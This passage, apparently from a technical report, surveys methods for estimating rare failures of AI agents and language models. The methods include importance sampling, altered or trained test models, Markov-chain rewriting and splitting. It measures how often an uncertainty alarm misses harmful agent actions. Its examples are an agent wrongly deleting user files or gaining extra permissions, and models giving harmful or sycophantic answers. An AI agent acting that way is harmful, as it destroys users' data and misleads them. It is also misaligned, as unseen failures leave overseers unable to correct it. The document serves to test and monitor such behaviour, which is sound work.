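The search for a failure drew many starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median agent failed after 5 episodes instead of 1,000 in driving, and after 33 instead of 110,000 for the humanoid. The median speed-up was 198 times in driving and 3,100 times for the humanoid.

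Estimating the failure probability is harder, because the test has to reach every kind of failure instead of just one. The researchers drew starting conditions from the deployment distribution and accepted each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. They ran the agent only on the accepted conditions and weighted each result in inverse proportion to its acceptance probability. This method needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 in driving (a gain of 14 times), and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (34 times), to be within a factor of 3 of the true value 95% of the time. These are the relevant gains for measuring a rate.

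The square root appears for the same reason as in the best split calculated earlier for the miss rate. In the running example, a perfect predictor would accept 1% of routine requests, 14% of ambiguous ones and 55% of stale-state ones. The test would then contain 84% routine requests, 11% ambiguous ones and 5% with stale state, which is almost the same as the earlier split.

This method needs no graded score and no gradients, but the weaker agents must fail in ways similar to the final one. If a new version of an agent fails in a new way, the predictor may give that failure a very low probability. The test would then rarely draw it, and most estimates would be too low. Uesato and colleagues point out that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the risk, which helps with coverage. For the humanoid, they also made the predictor give higher probabilities to starting positions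 unlike any it had seen. As a further safeguard, they suggest running direct sampling alongside and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This requires at most twice as much simulation as direct sampling alone.

### Test distributions that respond to the situation

Both 2018 studies chose the test conditions before each run, but later methods also choose disturbances during the run. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023), simulated drivers learn when to make a dangerous move. Most moments on a road are uneventful, so the method removes those from the training data and learns only from the critical ones. The paper reports that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, a far larger gain than those in 2018.

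Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer used a neural network that looks at the current state and outputs a bell curve for the next disturbance. On the pendulum, it learned to push left when the pendulum leaned left and right when it leaned right. One network could therefore reach both kinds of fall. As in the earlier weights, the terms for the agent and its environment cancel, which leaves

w = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

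where xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state.

Training starts with a set of complete runs. In each round, the current network generates new runs, and each either replaces an old one or is discarded. A new run is more likely to replace an old one if it is closer to failure and if its probability in deployment is high relative to how often the network generates it. The network then learns to imitate the updated set. The method needs a graded score and known disturbance probabilities, but no gradients through the system being tested. Delecki and colleagues note that some rival methods may need such gradients for larger problems. Those methods would then be unusable on most agents that use ordinary software tools.

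With 50,000 runs per trial, including those used for training, the average error was between 2% and 6% on the pendulum, a pedestrian crossing, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. The failure probabilities were between 20 and 66 in a million. These are good results, but the disturbances were all numbers, such as forces and sensor errors, so the method would need changes to handle an agent's text messages.

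Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, tried another way to cover separate failure regions. A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a reversible mapping between a complicated distribution and a simple bell curve. They ran the cross-entropy method in the bell curve's space, where searching is easier, and mapped the results back. They defined two failure regions in each system they tested.

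| System | Error of ordinary cross-entropy | Error with the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | −92% | +46% |
| Racing car | −96% | −4% |
| F-16 | −100% | −61% |

The flow helped in every case, but only the racing-car estimate was accurate. Training the flow took between 100,000 and a million simulations. Failures in these systems had probabilities between 0.4% and 0.7%, so counting failures in the training runs would have given a relative error below 4%. The method is more attractive if the tester can reuse one flow for many definitions of failure, as Kruse and colleagues suggest.

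### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a fast model that predicts the outcome of a slow test. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) used one in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* to test a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and recorded only whether the network found the runway.

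The surrogate was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested point. In each round it suggested three new tests:

- A point where its prediction was most uncertain.
- A point on the predicted boundary between success and failure.
- A point inside a predicted failure region, chosen with a preference for likely conditions.

In 999 tests, the method found 571 failures, whereas direct sampling would have found about 6. It estimated the failure probability at 0.58%, and the estimate stabilized after just over 400 tests.

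Moss and colleagues also compared the three kinds of test on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and a budget of 90 tests. Using only boundary tests gave an error of 94%, because the method could spend its whole budget on one region. Using only points in predicted failure regions gave an error of 22%, using only uncertain points gave 4.4%, and combining all three gave 3.6%. With two failure regions, most of the accuracy therefore came from testing where the surrogate was uncertain.

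For a system that always gives the same output for the same input, Moss and colleagues compute the failure probability from the surrogate's predictions over a fine grid of conditions. If the surrogate wrongly labels a region as safe, that region adds nothing to the estimate, and no weight can correct the omission. When outcomes are random, as they usually are for an agent, the method weights the observed outcomes instead. The grid is practical only for very few quantities. With 500 values per quantity, it has 250,000 points for two quantities and about 31 trillion for five.

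### Covering both parts of the miss rate

All these studies estimate a single failure probability, but a miss rate also requires the probability of harmful mispredictions that raise an alarm. A tester can estimate both by running the cross-entropy method twice with different danger scores. The first score rises as a run gets closer to harm with the uncertainty signal below the alarm threshold, and the second rises as a run gets closer to harm with the signal above it. The signal's value already shows how close a run is to the required side of the threshold, so it can serve as that part of each score.

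Suppose that in the clock example a fast clock never raises an alarm and a slow one always does. The two are equally likely to cause harm, so the true miss rate is 0.5. The cross-entropy method would give one bell curve centred at 4.23 for misses and another at −4.23 for caught cases. The table compares ways to use 2,000 runs in the final test.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All runs aimed at misses | Reports a miss rate of 1 |
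| 90% aimed at misses, 10% from deployment | Reports 1 in more than 99% of tests |
| Two separate samples of 1,000 runs | Standard error 0.024 |
| One shared sample, half aimed at each | Standard error 0.026 |
| One shared sample: 45% misses, 45% caught, 10% from deployment | Standard error 0.028 |

Mixing in deployment cases can't replace a search for caught harmful cases. In the second row, only 200 runs come from deployment, and the chance that they include a caught harmful case is 0.6%.

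The shared samples do slightly worse than the separate ones here, partly because the number of runs aimed at each target varies by chance. Drawing exactly 1,000 runs from each distribution would remove the difference between the third and fourth rows.

A real alarm rarely divides cases so neatly. In the running example, the signal catches 20% of the harm caused by stale state, so a test aimed at misses from stale state will also produce caught cases. The tester discards these when using separate samples but counts them in the denominator when using a shared sample, which also cancels any constant error in the weights. Separate samples are better when misses and caught cases occur in very different situations and the tester has a good distribution for each.

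A sensible default is to fit the two distributions separately and then draw one shared sample from both, with some deployment cases mixed in. Each run's weight is

w = p / (0.45 × q₁ + 0.45 × q₂ + 0.1 × p)

where q₁ is the distribution aimed at misses and q₂ the one aimed at caught cases. The tester has to calculate the probability of every run under all three distributions, whichever one produced it. No weight can then exceed 10, and every harmful run counts.

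Overlooking a failure region can bias the estimated miss rate in either direction. If the search for misses left out 54% of their probability, as on the pendulum, and the search for caught cases left out nothing, a true miss rate of 0.5 would be estimated as 0.32. If only the search for caught cases left out 54%, the estimate would be 0.68. If both searches left out 54%, the estimated miss rate would be correct, even though both estimated probabilities would be less than half their true values.

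## Importance sampling for language-model agents

The methods from driving simulation change forces, delays and other events in the environment. A language-model agent adds more randomness because it writes by randomly drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the same request and files, it might fail to recheck a folder before deleting anything in only one run out of 10,000. To make such runs more common in a test, the tester has to change how the model writes.

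### The weight of a text

Suppose an altered version of the agent writes the test runs, while the situations and the tools stay as they are in deployment. Everything except the agent's own words then cancels from the weight, which leaves a product over the tokens the agent wrote:

w = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | everything before it) / q(yᵢ | everything before it)

Here yᵢ is the agent's i-th token, p is the original model and q is the altered one. If the tester has also changed the mix of situations, they multiply the product by p(s)/q(s).

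Small differences in the per-token ratio compound quickly. A ratio of 1.05 at every token gives a weight of about 17,000 after 200 tokens, and a ratio of 0.95 gives 0.000035. If a test contained one harmful run of each kind, the first would count almost 500 million times as much as the second.

Weights that differ between harmful runs make the estimated miss rate less reliable, but a factor that all harmful runs share does not. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that most ratios are within about 10% of the typical one. If the logarithm of the whole weight is normally distributed, the effective sample size shrinks as follows.

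| Altered tokens per run | Effective share of the sample | Out of 10,000 harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 6,100 |
| 200 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 67 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | fewer than 1 |

An agent that plans, runs commands and reads the results can easily write more than 1,000 tokens.

The tester also needs the probability of every token under both models, with the sampling settings used in deployment. A company that offers a model only through its online service may not return these probabilities, and outsiders can't alter the model's internals.

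### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A harm frequency of 1 in 10,000 can arise because one task in 10,000 always ends in harm, or because every task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of it. Changing how the model samples its words helps only in the second case. In the first, the tester has to find the dangerous task.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often random inputs make a model choose a particular rare token next. They used three small language models and always took the most likely next token, so all the randomness was in the input. Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal digits or English words. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and distribution to find the true probabilities, and selected target tokens with probabilities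 between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One treated each position in the input separately and sampled tokens more often if they tended to push the model towards the target. The other took a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

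Wu and Hilton compared these with activation extrapolation, which uses ordinary inputs instead of searching for failing ones. For each input, it records the model's final internal state, the list of numbers that determines the next token. The main version splits each state into two uncorrelated parts and pairs the first part of each state with the second part of every other state. This can turn 65,536 states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method works if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated.

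Importance sampling was generally more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat direct sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling will probably fail if the search can't find a single failing input. Importance sampling over situations carries over more easily to a file-handling agent, because harm there depends on what a command does to the disk, which can't be read from the model's internal state at one token. But real requests are not strings of independent tokens, so they need a better model of p(s).

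### An altered model as the test distribution

Angell and colleagues kept the request fixed and estimated how often a model gives a harmful answer to it. Their test distribution was the same model with its internal activity shifted to make harmful answers more common. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they could either draw each token from a blend of the altered and original models, or let the altered model begin the answer and the original model finish it. After the switch, each token's probability ratio is 1, so the rest of the answer leaves the weight unchanged.

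The blend protects less than the defensive mixture of whole runs described earlier, where a 10% share capped the weight of a run at 10. A 10% share at every token caps only each token's ratio at 10, so the weight of a run can reach 10²⁰ after 20 tokens. A tester can get the stronger cap by choosing one model at the start of each run to write the whole text, then calculating the text's probability under both models.

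Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to choose the size of the shift, the blend and the switching point by the cross-entropy method, then applied the same settings to all the requests. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their sampling method also worked for making things up and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), neither of which involves harmful requests. The gain was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

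The check on these results is weakest for the rarest events. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per request as its reference and left out requests with no harmful answer among those samples. For requests with a true probability of a harmful answer of 1 in 10,000, this would remove more than a third of the reference values and leave the rest about 58% too high on average. Some importance-sampling estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far too small for direct sampling to confirm.

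All of these tests used single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. For conversations, Angell and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the ratios across the model's turns, and the terms for a simulated user's replies cancel out. They did not test this formula.

### Training the test model

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the model to use as the test distribution. The training rewarded the copy for a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, and penalised it for moving away from the original's token probabilities. The penalty grew when the observed importance weights became too uneven. The researchers then froze the copy and drew fresh runs from it for the estimate.

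The penalty is there because making the event common is only half the job. If P is the event's true probability, r is the share of test runs in which it occurs, and D is the variance of the weights among those runs divided by their squared mean, then

variance of the estimate / P² = (1 − r + D) / (r × n)

for n runs. Suppose half of the test runs contain the event. With equal weights, D is 0 and 100 runs give a relative error of 10%. With D = 9, the same precision takes 1,900 runs. Yang and colleagues set their training to aim for about that much unevenness.

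The experiments covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. The models wrote 10 to 50 tokens after a fixed prompt, and most of the events were that a particular token appeared somewhere in the text. These events have no bearing on safety, but their true probabilities are unusually easy to estimate. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the target token even when it samples a different one. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate from every run. With about a million runs, this method estimated one event's probability at 4 in a billion, with a standard error below 1% of that value.

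For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, after accounting for training. The cross-entropy method gave no measurable gain on the 50-token texts.

The remaining error is large for a miss rate. With 128 runs per estimate, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 15 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the truth. Suppose the true miss rate is 0.5 and the tester estimates P(missed) and P(caught) separately. If P(caught) is right, the estimated miss rate is 0.94 when P(missed) is 15 times too high and 0.06 when it is 15 times too low. More runs reduce the error, but the advantage over direct sampling shrinks as the required precision rises. The strictest target in the published comparisons is a factor of about 3, which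 in this example still allows estimates from 0.24 to 0.76.

Training also adds a fixed amount of time. For 10-token texts on GPT-2 Small, it took as long as about 46,000 direct runs. The next table shows some results for events in which three given words all had to appear, either in a set order or in any order. The target was for the estimate to be within a factor of ten of the true value in 95% of repetitions.

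| Event | Probability | Cost of direct sampling divided by cost of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Any order | 5 in 10,000 | 0.09 |
| Set order | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 |
| Set order | 3 in 100,000 | 1.4 |
| Any order | 3.7 in a million | 11 |
| Set order | 1.25 in a million | 35 |

Harm in the running example occurs in 5.79 of every 10,000 episodes. At that frequency and this level of precision, using the trained model would probably take more computation than direct sampling. Yang and colleagues also trained a separate copy for each event, always with the same prompt. An agent that handles 1,000 different tasks would need either 1,000 separately trained copies or one copy that works for all of them, which nobody has tried with this method.

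The training score doesn't have to define harm exactly. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command, which is necessary for the failure but not sufficient. A score that is too narrow weakens coverage, which is worse than wasting runs on harmless cases, as a score that is too broad does. Rewarding delete commands would work well for estimating a miss rate because it favours harmful runs whether or not they raise an alarm. Rewarding low uncertainty as well would make the caught cases rare.

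### Rewriting runs with the original model

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, leave the model unaltered. Their program takes a text the model has written, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then compares the scores of the two versions. For texts of a fixed length, it accepts the new one with probability

min(1, e^(b × (new score − old score)))

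where b sets how strongly the program prefers high scores. With b = 0.5, it always accepts a text with a higher score, and accepts one that scores 2 points lower 37% of the time. The result is a Markov chain, a sequence in which each text depends only on the one before. After enough steps, it draws each text with a probability proportional to p × e^(b × score), so the weight is proportional to e^(−b × score).

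The token probabilities cancel, so the tester needs only the texts and their scores. Dorman and colleagues point out that the method could therefore work on closed models. But the company's service would have to let the tester continue a partly written answer. With an agent, the tester would also have to restore the files to their state when the run was cut.

Dorman and colleagues also need the constant factor in the weights to calculate a probability. They estimate it by combining chains with different values of b and some ordinary samples. Calculating a miss rate doesn't require this constant if missed and caught cases come from the same chain, but the chain has to move between the two kinds of case often enough to sample both properly.

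The main experiment used a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. It produced texts of 100 tokens, which were scored by reading difficulty or by probability. With roughly the same number of generated tokens, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. Doubling the length of the chains changed a few of the most extreme estimates by almost 100%, so those are probably accurate only to an order of magnitude.

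### Which events each method can reach

Yang and colleagues argue that neither of the other two methods can handle very rare events. They object that Angell and colleagues need examples of the behaviour to build and tune the altered model, and these are hard to get when the behaviour is rare. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the examples can come from elsewhere and the tuning uses texts from altered models, which show the behaviour more often.

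The objection to the Markov chain rests on an experiment in which Yang and colleagues tested the chain on five token events. It did well on an event with a probability of 6.2 in 10,000, which it estimated as 6.0 in 10,000, and reasonably well on one with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000, which it estimated as 0.74 in 100,000. It never produced any of the three rarer events, so it estimated their probabilities as zero. The trained copies produced each of the five events in 17% to 62% of their runs.

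The developers of a rival method ran this small test. They used the same untuned settings for every event and generated 128,000 texts per event, whereas Dorman and colleagues had generated about 8 million for each score. Both methods also had an almost ideal score to guide them, the probability of the target token itself. A tester looking for mistaken deletions would have a much less informative score, and the trained model might then also be less able to reach rare events.

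| Method | What the tester needs | Rarest event checked against a separate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Access to the model's internals, examples of the behaviour | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Access to the model's internals, a score that can guide training | About 1 in a billion |
| Dorman and colleagues | Texts from the model, a graded score | About 1 in 90,000, in the test by Yang and colleagues |

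All three methods can measure harm as frequent as in the running example, so the choice depends more on what access the tester has.

### Extrapolating from more frequent failures

A tester can avoid importance weights by measuring common failures directly and extrapolating to rare ones. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes more than 10 files in 1 of 1,000 runs, and more than 100 files in 1 of 10,000. If the pattern continues, the agent deletes more than 1,000 files in 1 of 100,000 runs.

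Jones and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models. Dorman and colleagues describe the method as estimating how likely rare behaviour is on a small set of test prompts, then extrapolating to the much larger number of prompts a model receives in use. The method uses extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. It needs a probability of harm for each test prompt. Angell and colleagues note that Jones and colleagues found sampling too computationally demanding for this and instead used the probability of one fixed harmful text.

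Angell and colleagues tried a similar forecast with their own estimates. If F is the share of prompts whose probability of harm is at or below some level, then

chance that at least one of n new prompts is above that level = 1 − Fⁿ

If one prompt in 1,000 is above a given level, a batch of 1,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of containing at least one. One study used about 2,300 reworded requests to accurately predict the worst cases among another 5,400. But the second set was little more than twice as large as the first, and a random split put rewordings of the same requests in both. Predicting the worst cases among a million requests from a sample of a thousand would be much harder.

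The main assumption is that rare failures follow the same pattern as common ones, and the evidence for this is mixed. Wu and Hilton tested activation extrapolation, which relies on a similar assumption, and found that it beat direct sampling. But Dorman and colleagues found that extreme scores in their stories were more common than a bell curve would imply, so extrapolating from one would have underestimated how often they occur. Deletions may break the pattern completely, because one command with the wrong path can remove a user's whole personal folder.

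Extrapolating a miss rate also assumes that the signal's performance on common errors predicts its performance on rare ones. In the running example, most small errors might occur in routine tasks, where the signal misses 10% of harm. A tester who extended that figure to all harm would report a miss rate of 0.10 instead of 0.525. Extrapolation takes little enough effort to be worth running as a cross-check, but it is a poor substitute for testing the signal on harmful cases.

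### Calculating the miss rate

None of these studies measured an uncertainty signal, but their weighting method needs little change to estimate a miss rate. The altered agent generates the test runs, and the tester multiplies the token ratios within each harmful run to get that run's weight. The estimated miss rate is again the share of the total weight that belongs to harmful runs the signal missed.

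The uncertainty signal must be the one the deployed agent would have produced. Altering a model to make mistaken deletions more likely may also make it more confident in them. The tester should therefore calculate the signal by running the original model on the text up to the point where the alarm would be raised. The table shows four harmful runs, with invented numbers and an alarm threshold of 0.5.

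| Run | Weight | Signal from altered model | Signal from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

With the original model's signal, runs B and C are misses, and the estimated miss rate is 0.003 / 0.010 = 0.3. With the altered model's signal, all four runs look like misses, and the estimate is 1. A larger test would not correct this error, because the weights adjust only for how often a text occurs, not for a signal from the wrong model.

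How to recompute the signal depends on its type:

- If the signal comes from token probabilities, it costs almost nothing extra, because the weight already requires the original model's probabilities for the same text.
- If it comes from disagreement between several attempts, the original model has to make those attempts. They don't enter the weight, since the deployed agent would draw them in the same way.
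- If the agent writes its confidence into the run, the original model can take over for those words, which gives them a ratio of 1.

The tester can also leave out part of the weight. Under the counting rule in the running example, the first harmful step determines whether a run is a miss, so the product can stop at that step. The agent's later output then doesn't add to the spread of the weights.

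An altered model would help most with routine tasks, which cause harm in 1 of 10,000 runs and took up 86,800 of the 102,000 runs in the best split calculated earlier. If the tenfold saving that Angell and colleagues found at about this probability applied here, about 8,700 routine runs could replace those 86,800. It may not apply, since some of the harm in routine tasks will come from unusual files or commands rather than an unlucky choice of words.

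Run length is a bigger obstacle. The tests by Yang and colleagues stopped at 50 tokens and those by Dorman and colleagues at 100, and all used fixed prompts and no tools. A tester could alter the agent only while it writes the delete command, perhaps 50 tokens in a run of 2,000, and use the original model for the rest. According to the earlier table, this would keep 61% of the effective sample. But if the mistake came earlier, such as a decision not to list the folder again, the test would produce it no more often than direct sampling.

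## Reaching rare events in stages by splitting

Importance sampling needs a test distribution that makes harm common without giving a few runs most of the weight. A tester who can't build one can use splitting instead. The tester runs the agent and its environment exactly as in deployment, pauses the runs from time to time, copies those that have come closest to harm and drops some of the others.

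Splitting replaces one very small probability with several larger ones. Suppose harm occurs in one episode in a million, and the tester has a score that shows how close an episode came to it. If one episode in ten reaches the first level of the score, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through six levels, then

P(harm) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

Each factor is easy to estimate by counting. With n independent runs per stage, the squared relative error of each factor is 0.9 / (0.1 × n), or 9/n, so the squared relative error of the product of all six is about 54/n. Getting the relative error down to 10% therefore takes 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, while direct sampling would need 100 million.

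The real saving is smaller because copied runs resemble each other. Beck and Zuev report that with well-tuned settings this multiplies the variance by about four, which cuts the saving from about 3,000 times to about 800. For stages of one in ten, which they describe as nearly optimal, their approximate formula is

saving = 0.03 / (P × (log₁₀ P)²)

In the running example, where the frequency of harm is 5.79 in 10,000, the formula gives a saving of only about a factor of 5. Splitting is most useful for much rarer events.

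### One round with eight runs

Suppose a tester starts eight runs of the file-handling agent, each with a weight of 1/8, and pauses them after the agent has listed the folder. In runs G and H, another program has changed the folder since then, so they get high scores. The tester puts these two in one group and the other six in another, and gives each group four places in the next stage. To fill each place, the tester draws a run at random from the group, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. One possible result is:

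| Run | Score | Weight before | Copies drawn | Weight of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.1875 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 | |
| C | 0.2 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.1875 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 | |
| E | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 | |
| F | 0.3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.1875 |
| G | 0.7 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.0625 |
| H | 0.8 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.0625 |

The four copies in the group with G and H equally share that group's total weight of 0.25, so each has a weight of 0.0625. The other group's four copies share 0.75, including the weight they took over from B, D and E. The total weight is still 1. All eight runs continue with fresh random draws until the next pause. If one copy of H ends in harm and no other run does, the estimated probability of harm is 0.0625. Further rounds can produce much smaller weights, so even a few runs can represent a rare event.

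This procedure is unbiased because each run keeps its weight on average. Run A gets an average of 4 × 0.125 / 0.75 = 2/3 of a copy, and each copy weighs 0.1875, which gives 0.125. Run G gets an average of two copies, each weighing 0.0625, which also gives 0.125. The tester can group the runs in any way, as long as the choice uses only what has happened so far and every non-empty group gets at least one place. But the draw within a group has to be random, because always keeping the highest-scoring run would bias the estimate upwards if higher scores mean more danger.

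These weights depend only on the copying, so the tester doesn't need the probability of any word or event. The weights also don't become more uneven just because the agent writes more text. Splitting therefore avoids the main obstacle to using importance sampling on long agent runs.

### Whole cases and partial runs

The procedure above is weighted-ensemble sampling, which branches partial runs. Adaptive multilevel splitting usually works on complete cases. The tester runs a set of cases to the end and sets the first level at the score that the highest-scoring tenth reach. The tester then discards the cases below it and copies the survivors until the set is full again. A Markov chain makes small random changes to the copies, such as a different file date or a slower disk. It rejects any change that takes a case below the level and accepts the others at rates that keep the cases in their deployment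 proportions. The tester repeats this until enough cases cause harm, then multiplies together the shares that survived each stage.

Branching takes less compute per case because each copy reuses the first part of the run. But Beck and Zuev point out that copies also keep any uncertain quantity that was fixed at the start. For an agent, this includes the user's request and the original files, so every copy of a run that began with a harmless request has that same request.

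A tester who branches runs therefore has to cover the different situations from the beginning. One option is to start with extra stale-state runs and give each run an initial weight of p(s)/q(s) divided by the number of runs. Splitting preserves these weights on average, just as it preserves equal weights.

### Weighted-ensemble sampling on language models

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied the method to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The model writes many answers to one prompt in parallel, pausing at set points. At each pause, the program groups the unfinished answers, gives each group about the same number of places, and draws the copies as in the example.

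They first grouped the answers by the score that defines the event, such as a toxicity rating. It is usually hard to tell from an answer's first few words how toxic it will become, so they also tried a hybrid that groups answers by the model's internal state at first, then switches to the event score. In both versions the deployed model writes every word, and neither needs extra training.

The main test used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The rare event was a toxic story after a fixed opening, which occurred in about 12.4 of every million stories. Each method could generate 14,336 stories, and the researchers repeated the test 40 times.

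| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation between repetitions, per million | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 21.4 | 70.0 | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, event score only | 18.6 | 47.9 | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, best hybrid shown | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.16 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 13.7 | 43.1 | 0.47 |
| Method of Angell and colleagues | 16.7 | 37.2 | 0.62 |

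Twisted sequential Monte Carlo learns functions that steer the text towards the event. The paper doesn't report efficiencies for the last two methods, so the figures here are the variance of direct sampling divided by each method's variance. The same calculation reproduces the paper's figures for the other three methods.

The average estimates are a poor basis for ranking the methods. The reference value of 12.4 comes from 13 toxic stories in about a million, so it has a relative error of 28%, and the averages have relative errors between 25% and 52%. The standard deviations are more informative, and they show that grouping by the event score alone was worse than direct sampling, even though 97% of the final stories were toxic. The best hybrid was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Beck and Zuev's formula predicts a saving of about 100-fold for an event this rare, so most of the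 possible gain depends on finding a better score.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful requests, using 1,024 answers per estimate. In three categories for Llama, the hybrid's average estimates differed from the reference values by 14% to 26%, less than any other method's. In two of these categories, 2.6% and 3.8% of answers were harmful, and the hybrid's estimates varied at least as much as estimates from 1,024 direct samples would. In the third, where 0.25% of answers were harmful, they varied less than half as much as direct estimates would. These comparisons are rough because they rest on only five repetitions, but they fit the expectation that splitting helps more with rarer events.

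In the running example, routine tasks cause harm in one run in 10,000, and the best allocation calculated earlier gave them 86,800 runs. A twofold gain would reduce that number to about 40,000, and the 19-fold gain from Beck and Zuev's formula would reduce it to about 4,600.

### Splitting in a model's internal states

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used adaptive multilevel splitting to estimate how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular rare token, a problem Wu and Hilton had studied. Small random changes to a text can alter its meaning completely, so they applied the changes to the model's final internal state instead, a list of 512 numbers.

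They recorded internal states from ordinary inputs and fitted a probability distribution to them. The score was the target token's rating minus the highest rating of any other token, so the event occurred when the score reached zero. At each level, a Markov chain moved the surviving states towards values more typical of the fitted distribution and rejected any move that took a state's score below that level.

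The tests covered three models with one, two and four layers, eight kinds of input, and target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The best method depended on how errors were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did better than activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate.

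Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had ranked it above extrapolation, but they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. This adjustment may explain some of the disagreement.

When estimating a miss rate, overestimating P(missed) is cautious because it makes the signal look worse than it is, but overestimating P(caught) makes the signal look better than it is.

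The fitted distribution can also bias the result. It treats the coordinates of the internal state as independent after a rescaling that removes only their correlations. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, most visibly for inputs of hexadecimal digits, to a poor fit in the extremes of this distribution. Running the Markov chain longer wouldn't fix that. The search can also reach internal states that no real text produces. Estimates for a file-handling agent would have the same kind of error if the Markov chain changed requests and files according to a poor model of how often they occur.

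### A score for missed mispredictions

The ideal score at a pause is the probability that the run will end in the event. Liu and colleagues derive a variance formula that explains why. In a large test, a group's contribution at each pause is proportional to

(probability of the group)² × variance / share of runs given to the group

The variance has two parts: how much the runs in the group differ in their chances of ending in the event, and how much those chances will change before the next pause. Good groups therefore contain runs with similar chances. The score only has to sort runs into such groups, so its values don't need to be accurate probabilities.

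A misprediction counts as missed only if it is harmful and the signal is quiet, meaning at or below the alarm threshold. If the score tracks harm alone, quiet runs will appear in the test only in proportion to the miss rate. The table shows what a tester should expect from 1,000 runs close to harm, compared with a test that splits quiet runs and loud runs (those above the threshold) into separate groups of equal size.

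| True miss rate | Quiet runs, score tracks harm only | Quiet runs, separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 500 |

A score based only on harm produces fewer misses as the signal improves. The tester has to separate the groups at every pause, starting early in the episode. If the tester separated them only at the last pause, the 500 quiet runs would all be copies of the same 10 runs.

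When several measures must all reach a threshold but the method needs a single number, Beck and Zuev suggest using the lowest measure. The harm measure could be 0.1 for a routine run, 0.5 once the agent's file list is out of date, 0.8 once it has drafted a command that would delete the wrong file, and 1 once the file is deleted. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the quietness measure could be (1 − signal) / 0.5, capped at 1.

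| Run | Harm | Signal | Quietness | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletion drafted, loud signal | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong deletion drafted, signal just above the threshold | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Routine run | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Adding the measures would rank the routine run above the first dangerous one simply because its signal is quiet. Taking the lowest avoids this.

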